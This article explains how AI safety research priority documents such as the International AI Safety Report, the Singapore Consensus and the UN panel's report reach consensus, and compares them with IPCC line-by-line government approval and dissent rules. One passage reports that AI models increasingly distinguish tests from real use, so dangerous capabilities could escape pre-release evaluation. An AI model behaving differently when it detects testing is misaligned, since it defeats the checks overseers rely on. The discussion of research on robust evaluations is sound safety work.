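# How Intergovernmental AI Research Priority Documents Reach Consensus

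## Research priority documents and the bodies that write them

A research priority document states which research problems in AI safety matter most, or reviews the evidence from which people draw such priorities. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, and how to limit the harm people can do with them. Since 2023 governments have commissioned or hosted several of these documents. Most concern general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide variety of tasks or which developers can adapt to do so. Scientists write most of the documents for officials. Few officials can check the underlying studies, so they rely heavily on the claim that the experts agree. The requirements for making that claim differ widely between documents.

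### The documents

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, followed in February 2026. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it carries and how to manage them, but does not recommend policies.

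The Singapore Consensus comes from scientific conferences that Singapore hosts. At a meeting in April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025). A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Casper and Mindermann (2026). The organisers want public and private investment in safety research to keep pace with investment in capabilities, and they offer the list of priorities as a guide to what to fund.

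The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 (United Nations, *FAQ*). The panel must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum of governments. Its first text, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), came out on 1 July 2026, days before the forum met in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) announced in a press release the same day that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

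Government delegations negotiate and agree on the wording of a summit declaration, and states then endorse the text or decline. The summits began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. A declaration records a shared political position and can steer later scientific work. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" to explain the focus of their 2026 edition.

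The Bletchley and Seoul summits also prompted several countries to found AI safety institutes (AISIs), government bodies that test and monitor new AI models. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* names the UK, the US, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France among them. Institutes sometimes publish together. The Singapore AISI's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation with its Korean counterpart, which examined whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can complete routine work without leaking data.

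### Reviews of evidence and lists of priorities

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report review the evidence, setting out what researchers have found and how sure anyone can be of it. The Singapore Consensus lists what researchers should work on next. Unlike a statement in a review, which can be false, a priority is a judgement that depends on the evidence as well as on which harms a person minds most and which problems look solvable.

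In each section of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues identify gaps in the evidence to guide future research. Tegmark and colleagues drew their list of priorities from that report and from the research agendas of other bodies, including the UK's institute, the US standards agency, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their chapter on risk assessment begins by referring the reader to the matching chapter of the safety report. A finding about testing shows how evidence in a review can become a research priority. According to the 2026 safety report, AI models now distinguish more often between a test and real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Casper and Mindermann's priorities on loss of control include evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

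Someone still has to decide how to respond to a finding, because the evidence alone does not determine the response. The same finding could just as well lead a researcher to study the inner workings of models or to ask for limits on where companies deploy them.

A list is easier to agree on than a ranking. The Singapore Conference on AI, presenting *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the need for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". Researchers can agree that thirty topics are valuable and still disagree about which one should be funded next. Organisers can often resolve an objection to a list by adding an item, but moving one topic up a ranking moves another down.

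### Where a view can enter or drop out

A view that serious researchers hold can be included in the document or left out at seven stages: mandate and scope, choice of authors, drafting, review, approval, wording, and record of dissent.

Before the experts start work, the mandate already limits what their document can cover. The General Assembly restricted the UN panel to the non-military domain, so the United Nations report leaves out autonomous weapons regardless of the state of the evidence. Tegmark and colleagues left out research on AI policy. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the safety report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Under the 2026 scope, bias would have received little attention even if every contributor had privately thought it the most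 urgent problem.

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the 40 seats on its panel. The Secretary-General recommended a list of candidates and the General Assembly appointed them, with no more than two members of any one nationality. Governments do not choose the safety report's writing group, the 30 or so experts who draft the text under Bengio. They do nominate people to the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Australia's representative on the panel was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

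These documents share some contributors. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. In 2026, Stephen Casper belonged to the safety report's writing group and was a lead writer of the Singapore text. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same view.

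Whoever writes the first draft settles most of the headings. In 2025 a planning committee of eight wrote the consultation draft of the Singapore Consensus, and the conference participants then commented on it in writing and in person. They could ask for changes, but they were working from the committee's outline, and it is harder to notice a missing topic than to object to a paragraph already in the draft.

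Reviewers can usually comment on a draft but not vote on it. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to subject specialists and a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers then incorporated comments "where appropriate", in their own judgement.

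The bodies differ in who gives final approval. The chair of the safety report has the final say and bears ultimate responsibility for the text. The UN panel's members decide on their own findings, which need no UN approval. In the climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*).

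A claim can stay in a document but be weakened by its verb. The United Nations panel wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members can accept that sentence whether they put the chance at one in a hundred or above one in two. Calibrated language gives each word for probability a defined range so that a single word does not cover both estimates.

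The bodies also differ in how they record dissent. The notice on procedures for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) provides for dissenting views to appear in the report. The UN panel used a general disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement but had published a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. The objection is right about the members' own differences, since the disclaimer doesn't show who disagrees or about what. The panel does report disagreement in the research literature. For instance, it says that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge and explains why.

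### Three meanings of consensus

People use the word "consensus" for three different things, and it matters which one a document rests on.

Consensus can mean that nobody objects to a text, even if some of those present dislike it or have no opinion of it. Governments often work this way. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that after months of difficult negotiations, all 193 UN member states reached consensus on the resolution that created the AI panel.

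Consensus can also mean that most members agree. In 2024 an earlier UN advisory body described its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, as "a majority consensus". The scientific panel's 2026 disclaimer has almost the same wording, with "broad" instead of "majority", and neither disclaimer gives a number.

Consensus can also mean that a chair listens to the discussion and judges, without a vote, that the group has arrived at a common view. The safety report has a similar rule. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, the chair and the secretariat (the staff who run the process and collect comments) seek consensus in the advisory panel, and the chair decides where they cannot reach it.

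A hypothetical example shows how much the three differ. Ten experts consider the sentence "Current safety tests will miss most dangerous capabilities in next year's models." Seven support it, two oppose it, and one says nothing.

If consensus means no objection, the two objections block the sentence. The seven can drop it or weaken it until the two stop objecting, and they will probably end with something like "Current safety tests may miss some dangerous capabilities", which all ten very likely believed before the meeting. The silent expert doesn't affect the result, because silence counts as consent. Some bodies have explicit rules for this. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a regulation under the AI Act, requires the panel's voting rules to include a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.

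If consensus means that most experts agree, whether the original sentence is included depends on the threshold. Agreement from seven of the ten experts is enough for a simple majority or a two-thirds threshold. At three quarters, the result depends on whether the organisers count the silent expert, which few readers would think to ask about. The sentence fails if they do, because seven out of ten is 70%, but passes if they don't, because seven out of nine is 78%.

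When the chair decides whether members agree, the result depends on the chair's judgment. A careful chair might have good reason to side with two objectors against seven other members if only those two had ever run the tests under discussion, even though many people would consider seven to two agreement.

| Meaning of consensus | What the document prints | What readers learn of the two objectors |
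|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | A weaker sentence, or none | Nothing |
| Most agree | The original sentence, if seven of ten meets the threshold | Nothing, or a general disclaimer |
| The chair finds agreement | The original, a weaker version or none, as the chair judges | Nothing, unless the rules allow a differing-views note |

A differing-views note is a footnote or appendix entry in which a named panel member records disagreement with the text. Without such a note or a published count, people outside the panel cannot tell how it split. The rules in the table also provide no way to tell whether an expert who stayed silent agreed, was unsure, or had not read the draft.

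### Why AI is a hard subject for consensus

Velasco and colleagues describe scientific consensus as the endpoint of a long process in which researchers replicate results, different methods lead to similar conclusions, and findings from several disciplines fit together. They judge that there is no such consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have.

Evidence about AI ages within months. The 2026 safety report covers research published before December 2025. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between threefold and eightfold in a year, roughly the interval between editions of the safety report. Bengio's team tries to keep up by publishing shorter updates, the second of which was Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), released that November in the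 *International AI Safety Report* series. Replication also takes time, and a careful repeat of an experiment may appear when the model it concerns is no longer in use. Two experts may also disagree because one of them last read the literature half a year before the other.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. According to the United Nations report, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the companies being evaluated largely developed the methods of safety evaluation. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders cannot easily check companies' claims by building a comparable system because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the companies also have internal systems more capable than any they have released. In many sciences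 a second laboratory would settle such a dispute, but the experts on an AI panel must often decide how far to trust a company's account, and they can reasonably disagree.

Two people can also accept the same sentence but understand its terms differently. Tegmark and colleagues found that authors in the field use "a variety of non-equivalent definitions" for the same terms, and they included a glossary that defines them only for their own document.

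Experts differ most over systems that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Evidence on effects that researchers can already measure is also mixed. The United Nations panel reports a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but it also cites Danish data that show almost no effect. Experts can therefore accept every study in the review and still disagree about priorities. One who expects rapid progress may want research on loss of control to come first, while one who expects a plateau may prefer work on the failures of present systems.

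## The climate panel: government approval line by line

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what researchers know about climate change. Its 195 members are governments. The panel does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review the literature and write an assessment every six or seven years, in three volumes. One working group covers the physical science, another the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways of limiting emissions. Each volume has a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments must agree on every sentence of it. De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, writes in *Governmental Approval* that few other international institutions give their members so much control over what they publish.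 The IPCC has written down its procedure in unusual detail, which makes it a useful standard for judging the looser arrangements for AI.

### From outline to final draft

The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps in an appendix to its governing principles. It tightened several of the steps after an outside review in 2010, which followed public criticism of errors in the 2007 assessment.

A report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, accredited observer organisations and the bureau (the experts whom governments elect to run an assessment) nominate participants, and the working group's bureau selects them. The participants draft an outline. Governments then decide in plenary whether they want the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but delegates examine its vocabulary closely. De Pryck reports that some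 have opposed the term "fossil fuel" even at this stage.

Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors. The bureau chooses from their lists and may add experts whose publications it knows. Each team should reflect the range of scientific views and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Nomination gives governments some influence over the choice of authors, but not over their conclusions. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that authors' ties to governments of their own nationality can bias the text.

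The lead authors write the first draft before any government comments. In that draft, they must identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" in the literature and give the arguments for each.

Two rounds of review follow. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and at least six unless the panel decides otherwise. Governments receive this draft for information only. Governments and experts then review the second draft together for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one integrated set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who must not have written or reviewed the material they oversee. They make sure that the authors properly consider substantive comments and that genuine controversies appear in the text (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025).

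Once a report is final, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so an outsider can look up a failed objection and read why the authors rejected it. The Sixth Assessment, completed in 2023, involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. That is about 250 comments per author.

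### The approval session

The IPCC uses three words for endorsement, each with a defined meaning. Governments "accept" the full report, meaning they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. Its cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". They "adopt", section by section, the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the three volumes together. They "approve" only the Summary for Policymakers, agreeing on each line.

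Governments comment in writing on two drafts of the summary before delegates meet. In the session, the authors sit on a podium and the chair opens the summary for discussion one sentence at a time. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors say whether the science allows them. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they form a huddle with the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the plenary for agreement, or the governments delete it. Consensus here means that nobody objects, so a passage is settled when nobody asks for the floor.

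Authors formally have a strong position because the summary must be consistent with the chapters. De Pryck writes that the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. But after governments approve a summary, the authors may also alter the chapters to match it, provided they list the changes in writing. The co-chairs of Working Group III submitted such a list in April 2014 under the title *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment*.

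The IPCC's tenth governing principle requires the panel to make its best efforts to reach consensus. If it cannot, members explain their differing views and may ask to have them recorded. Scientific differences belong in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure belong in the session report. De Pryck found that delegates rarely want the summary to name their country and usually ask for a reservation in the minutes. People who read only the summary will therefore seldom learn which government objected.

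The sessions have become long. Working Group III approved its latest summary online in 2022, meeting for 13 hours a day over 15 days, according to QUNO, the Quaker office at the United Nations, an observer at the session. Observers could speak only in plenary and had to submit their views on the contact groups in writing. For the Synthesis Report of March 2023, the authors had often copied the draft word for word from summaries that governments had already approved. Delegates still went through it line by line, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes them working until two in the morning on Thursday and around the clock on Friday. Small delegations can hardly keep up with such hours, and tired delegates have a reason to drop a sentence rather than fix it.

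### What governments change

Government review usually makes a summary longer. In recent assessments, the text grew by 17 to 53% during review and approval. The Working Group III session in Berlin in April 2014 is best known for its deletions, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) also records many ordinary edits that went in different directions.

Some edits improved the text. The draft attributed about 75% of the growth in annual emissions between 2000 and 2010 to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia objected to the focus on those two sectors. The approved sentence is more informative, attributing 47% to energy supply, 30% to industry, 11% to transport and 3% to buildings. Other edits made the text less clear. The draft stated that emissions rose faster from 2000 to 2010 than in each of the three previous decades. Canada, with Saudi Arabia's support,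 wanted to say only that they had risen in each of four decades. The compromise wording, "larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period", means nearly the same as the draft but takes longer to understand.

Delegates also tried to remove some text and failed. Several developing countries wanted to strike out the finding that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involve cuts of 40 to 70% in global emissions by 2050. They called the numbers prescriptive, but the numbers stayed in. When Saudi Arabia proposed taking the words "fossil fuels" out of a sentence on the causes of emissions growth, the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned of headlines about a few countries suppressing a finding. The words remain in the final version.

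In *Government influence in information production in international organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) analysed governments' written comments on draft summaries. They found that governments were more likely to try to shape the text when national interests were at stake, and that they concentrated on passages likely to affect who gains and who loses at home. In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) used records of the plenary negotiations for the Fifth and Sixth Assessments to place countries along a line according to which draft statements they supported or opposed. The main division was between old industrial powers such as the United States and newer ones such as China and India. Large polluters opposed one another more often than they opposed the countries most vulnerable to climate change.

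Hai argues that disputes of this kind change as the evidence improves, rather than fade. Large emitters can agree to stress the doubt while a finding is uncertain, but once it is firm, they can only argue about who should bear the cost. Hai calls the statistical support for the second part of this argument suggestive, but the 2014 session fits it well, since hardly anyone in Berlin disputed that emissions were rising.

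### The deletions of 2014

The Working Group III summary was meant to show how emissions had grown in countries at different income levels, using the World Bank's four groups, from low to high income. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that the missing material showed emissions levelling off in industrialised countries over the previous decade while growing rapidly in upper-middle-income countries. These figures bore directly on who ought to cut emissions, and governments were about to negotiate the climate agreement they concluded in Paris the following year.

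A contact group argued for three days over the grouping of countries by income. The authors said that income determined emissions more strongly than any other indicator they had assessed, and that using four groups made the countries within each group most alike. Several developing countries replied that income "does not capture history", meaning the emissions that rich countries had already put into the atmosphere. They also objected that the authors had sorted countries by income at a single date, so a country that had grown richer over forty years would count as middle-income for the whole period. According to Third World Resurgence, India, China, Brazil and others added that such groups departed from the IPCC's usual practice.

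These points were arguable, and a footnote or a second figure might have addressed them. Some countries proposed a footnote explaining that the categories had no meaning outside the report, but others rejected it. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from almost all of the section and use four similar groups under another name, but some countries refused that too.

On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, told the plenary that there was no consensus. The governments then deleted four figures, three that used the income groups and one that showed emissions by region. They could not agree on replacement wording, so they also deleted two paragraphs and part of a third. The United States, Norway, France and others asked to keep at least the references to the chapters containing the data, but Saudi Arabia opposed this, and the references were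 deleted too.

The section on international cooperation lost a larger share of its text. Its main author, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins, published his letter of protest two weeks later. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) recounts that the plenary reached the section at about ten on Friday night, and that a contact group then had two hours to produce acceptable text. The group cut almost 75% of the draft. In more than one case it removed a sentence because one or two countries wanted it out. Several delegates introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of research on their own work. Stavins blamed no country and considered the conflict of interest structural.

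The co-chairs answered in a letter, *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They confirmed that findings had been deleted because governments were unlikely to approve them all. But they added that the authors had agreed to the approved text and that the substance of the chapters and the longer Technical Summary had not changed, as Stavins himself had stressed. It is hard to know how freely authors consent at one in the morning when the whole section may otherwise be dropped.

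Some governments that had asked for the deletions were still dissatisfied. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Bolivia and the Maldives, that registered reservations or conditions about the full report and the Technical Summary at the final plenary. Within a week, governments had used both their right to record a differing view and their power to delete text, and the deletions had by far the greater effect on what policymakers read.

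Authors have some power in these meetings. De Pryck recounts that later in 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report, and the authors threatened to resign. According to the philosopher John Broome, who was one of them, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two camps reached agreement the next day.

### What authors leave out beforehand

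Sentences that authors never write, because they expect them to cause trouble, are harder to detect than deletions in plenary, which leave a trace in the drafts. De Pryck describes how authors and bureau members use governments' written comments to learn which statements will cross a "red line", and notes that this can lead to self-censorship. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, also suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments.

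Knowing about objections in advance can also help authors keep a finding in. In 2013, those responsible for the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given degree of warming, had learned from comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea. *Changing climate change* recounts how they prepared the chapter sentence by sentence with this resistance in mind. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions, but the governments eventually approved the passage, reportedly after all the others.

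Scientists may be cautious for reasons unrelated to delegates. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They collected published comparisons of earlier projections with later observations and added historical cases, including Arctic ozone loss. The IPCC's Working Group I had more often predicted too little change than too much. Sea level, for instance, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, whereas the panel's central projection had been below 2. Brysse and colleagues attributed the pattern to the norms of science, which lead researchers to want to appear restrained and dispassionate and to expect more proof of an alarming result than of a reassuring one.

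Brysse and colleagues' evidence supports the pattern of underprediction better than it supports scientists' caution as the explanation. They chose their cases rather than sampling them, and a comparison over little more than a decade can reflect natural variation. A projection may also be too low because the model lacks some physical process, even if the scientists who built it were not cautious. Brysse and colleagues also reported some overpredictions, and they presented the tendency as a hypothesis for further work.

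O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, studied a single decision more closely. In 2001 the IPCC considered a large rise in sea level from the West Antarctic ice sheet very unlikely in the twenty-first century. By the next assessment, in 2007, researchers had observed ice flowing faster than their models could explain, and the report included no projection for the ice sheet. Its range for sea-level rise by the end of the century, 18 to 59 centimetres, left out future rapid changes in ice flow, so the upper figure was not an upper limit, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for one.

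To find out how this happened, O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed participants and analysed IPCC documents. They concluded that the change came partly from new science and partly from how the panel had selected authors and how those authors worked together in their writing groups. The method is good at recovering the reasons people gave one another, but interviewees reconstruct events afterwards, and a study of one ice sheet cannot show how common such omissions are. Oppenheimer had also been an IPCC author, which gave the team access but meant it was not studying the panel entirely from outside. Leaving out a number that no model could support was defensible, but publishing a range that excluded the process that worried people most did damage.

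Both studies locate the caution mainly among scientists, during drafting. A panel that abolished government approval would still have it.

### Ownership and independence

Many of the people who wrote the 2014 report agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether it mattered. David Victor, another of its authors, complained, according to Pidcock, that a few countries can block findings that many scientists have worked on for years and consider robust. Several authors in Berlin joked that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. Everything governments removed from the summary remained in the full report, but far fewer people read that. The only philosopher still among the authors when they wrote the summary remarked in The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) that the name "Technical Summary" puts people off a document that is not particularly technical.

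Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the report, defended approval in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). They argued that going through a text line by line gives governments a share in it that they would not have if scientists handed it to them, and that without approval the IPCC would be one more producer of technical reports. Insulating the scientists, in their view, would also make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more openly about the politics of presenting data and, according to National Geographic (2014), to start those discussions earlier.

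Evidence suggests that this ownership has practical value. Geden et al. (2025) observe that governments usually do not question the approved view in the UN climate talks, where every decision also needs consensus. Delegates cannot easily dispute a number they agreed to a year earlier.

Governments' commitment to the reports they approve has limits. After governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States stated in the minutes that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. At the climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval can even give governments an argument against the science. Hai describes how fossil-fuel producers got references to a phase-out of fossil fuels removed from the Sixth Assessment's summary. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which presided over that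 year's climate conference, said there was "no science" behind calls for a phase-out. A spokesperson for the conference said it was simply quoting the science.

Ownership is therefore most valuable where governments have accepted something specific, such as the 40 to 70% cut, and has little value on a subject like international cooperation, where they agreed by removing the content. Stavins concluded that if the IPCC keeps reviewing research on international cooperation, it should not ask governments to approve that part unanimously, and should direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapters. But PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes Edenhofer as saying that the panel must find a way to present assessments of climate policy in approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant.

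The same choice came up when governments designed the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the argument in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel has no government plenary. Oweke warns that a panel can lose its scientific credibility if governments are heavily involved, and that its findings can be useless to officials if it is completely isolated from governments. He does not recommend line-by-line approval, but he values the climate panel's clear division of tasks between governments and experts, and the long review of drafts that its slow cycle allows. An annual AI report can't follow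 a cycle of six or seven years, so he wants the AI panel to earn trust through open decisions about its procedures, a wide range of views, and strict methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts.

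## The 2024 interim safety report: a rule for dissent and its first use

The International AI Safety Report has no approval session. Best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies inspired its rules, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, but no government can strike out a sentence. The chair decides the text, and panel members who still disagree can have their views printed in the report. One of the 32 members did so in May 2024, when the option was first available.

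### The chair and the panel

The British hosts of the Bletchley summit announced the report on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics were to summarise existing research on the most advanced AI, identify priorities for further research, and publish before the next summit, a little over six months later.

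The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short paragraphs. It came out on 1 February 2024, together with the names of the panel members, and its procedures apply only to the interim and full versions of the first report. The chair has final authority over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording, and also appoints a group of senior advisers. The secretariat, which the British government set up, recruits the writers and advises the chair on whom to choose.

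Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, and the chair does not choose the members. The panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The chair presides, the members comment on drafts, and the secretariat collates their comments and coordinates the edits.

One person therefore picks the writers, runs the panel's meetings and rules on objections to what the writers produce. Bengio had also taken a public position on one of the most disputed questions, whether society could lose control of advanced AI. The rules restrain the chair mainly by setting requirements for the report's content. The report should state clearly where experts agree, explain where the wider field is divided and why, and describe each side fairly. It should be open about its sources and its contributors' interests. It must also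 stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

No outside body checks whether the chair has met these duties, and the safety report has no counterpart to the IPCC's review editors. Its rules call for an open and publicly known process but do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments, so outsiders cannot find out what the objections were.

### Paragraphs 31 to 33

When panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If the panel has met and still cannot agree, the chair makes a final decision on the substance. The members then receive a near-final version of the report, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

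Suppose two members object to a sentence about the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In an IPCC plenary, they could hold up the sentence until the others weakened or deleted it. Under paragraphs 31 to 33, they can argue against it in the meetings, but if the chair is unconvinced, the sentence stays. They can then attach their names to a note objecting to it.

Although a note can't change the text, a chair who wants to present a united panel might soften a sentence to persuade a member to drop a planned note. The published notes would then show only the disagreements that remained, so a short list could mean either that the panel agreed from the start or that the chair often gave way.

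The rules do not define consensus, set a deadline for notes, or specify who words a note or whether the chair may answer it. Only panel members can have their dissent recorded in a note. The writers and senior advisers share credit for the report but have no equivalent option.

### The two Irish notes

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. It had 75 contributing experts, 16 of whom formed the writing group. A page headed "Differing views" follows the conclusion and the chair's closing note. It has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and the deputy director general of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

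In the first, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He granted that the text describes the future of AI as undecided, but worried that its language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity no matter what anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the text.

The second asks for additions to future editions. Seoighe wanted an assessment of how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, covering both social and technical aspects. He also wanted the report to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce these risks. He asked for a discussion of fundamental-rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission. These assessments examine a system's likely effect on people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it.

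Both notes concern choices that followed largely from the report's scope, and neither disputes a finding. Bengio's team set out to identify risks and ways of reducing them, and did not try to assess the benefits of AI comprehensively. A text with that brief will probably read as gloomy even if every sentence is fair. The request about regulation conflicted with the writers' strict application of policy neutrality. The rules forbid policy recommendations, but the writers left out all discussion of policy measures, even those they could have described without recommending them.

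The entries are in the third person ("Noted concern that…"), so a reader can't tell whether Seoighe or the secretariat chose the words. The chair printed no reply. The executive summary mentions that the contributors still disagree on several questions but does not refer to the notes, so an official who read only the summary would have missed them.

Seoighe did not oppose the project. Before publication, he told an interviewer that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate AI, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*. Bengio and colleagues prepared the full report under the same rules and published it in January 2025, when Seoighe was still Ireland's panel member.

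In an interview that month, Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described himself as a conduit for Irish AI researchers. He said they had pressed for more on human rights, and Ireland had objected to earlier drafts for that reason. The team in the UK addressed the objection in later versions, and one of the Irish researchers, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy, joined the core writing group. This sequence suggests that the objection had some effect, although the interview does not establish whether that was due to the printed note or the comments behind the scenes. By then Seoighe also described the report's task as asking "what can go wrong?", which is close to a defence of the emphasis he had criticised.

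### The other 31 members

The 31 other members added no notes. They may have been content with the text, and some praised it in public. In the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the Spanish nominee, Nuria Oliver, called the report the "most comprehensive and balanced view to date" of the risks of general-purpose AI. Ziv Katzir of Israel also found it balanced, so at least two members seem not to have shared Seoighe's view of the tone. However, the UK government had commissioned the report and had no reason to quote members who were unhappy with it.

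Contributors could agree on the text and still disagree about the risks. They wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Describing disputes openly gives readers fewer sentences to object to, because two experts with opposite views on whether AI could escape human control can both accept a sentence that describes experts as divided.

Members may also have had objections that they did not want to publish. A note carries the member's name and country. More than a dozen members worked for governments or the European Commission, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Marwan Alserkal of the UAE's Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. A colleague abroad could easily mistake a note from one of these members for their government's position, and an official might have needed permission to submit one. According to the July 2025 membership list for the report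 by Bengio and colleagues, members are also expected to share and promote its findings in their own countries, which is awkward for someone who has just dissented from them. No member has described holding back for these reasons, however, so this explanation is only an inference from their roles.

Some testimony suggests that the writers revised the text in response to objections. Yi Zeng, the Chinese nominee, wrote in the same press release that his major suggestions had been included in the report "at different levels from the beginning to the final version". Bengio thanked the panel for shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. Members have little reason to write a dissenting note about a chapter that has already been changed in response to their criticism.

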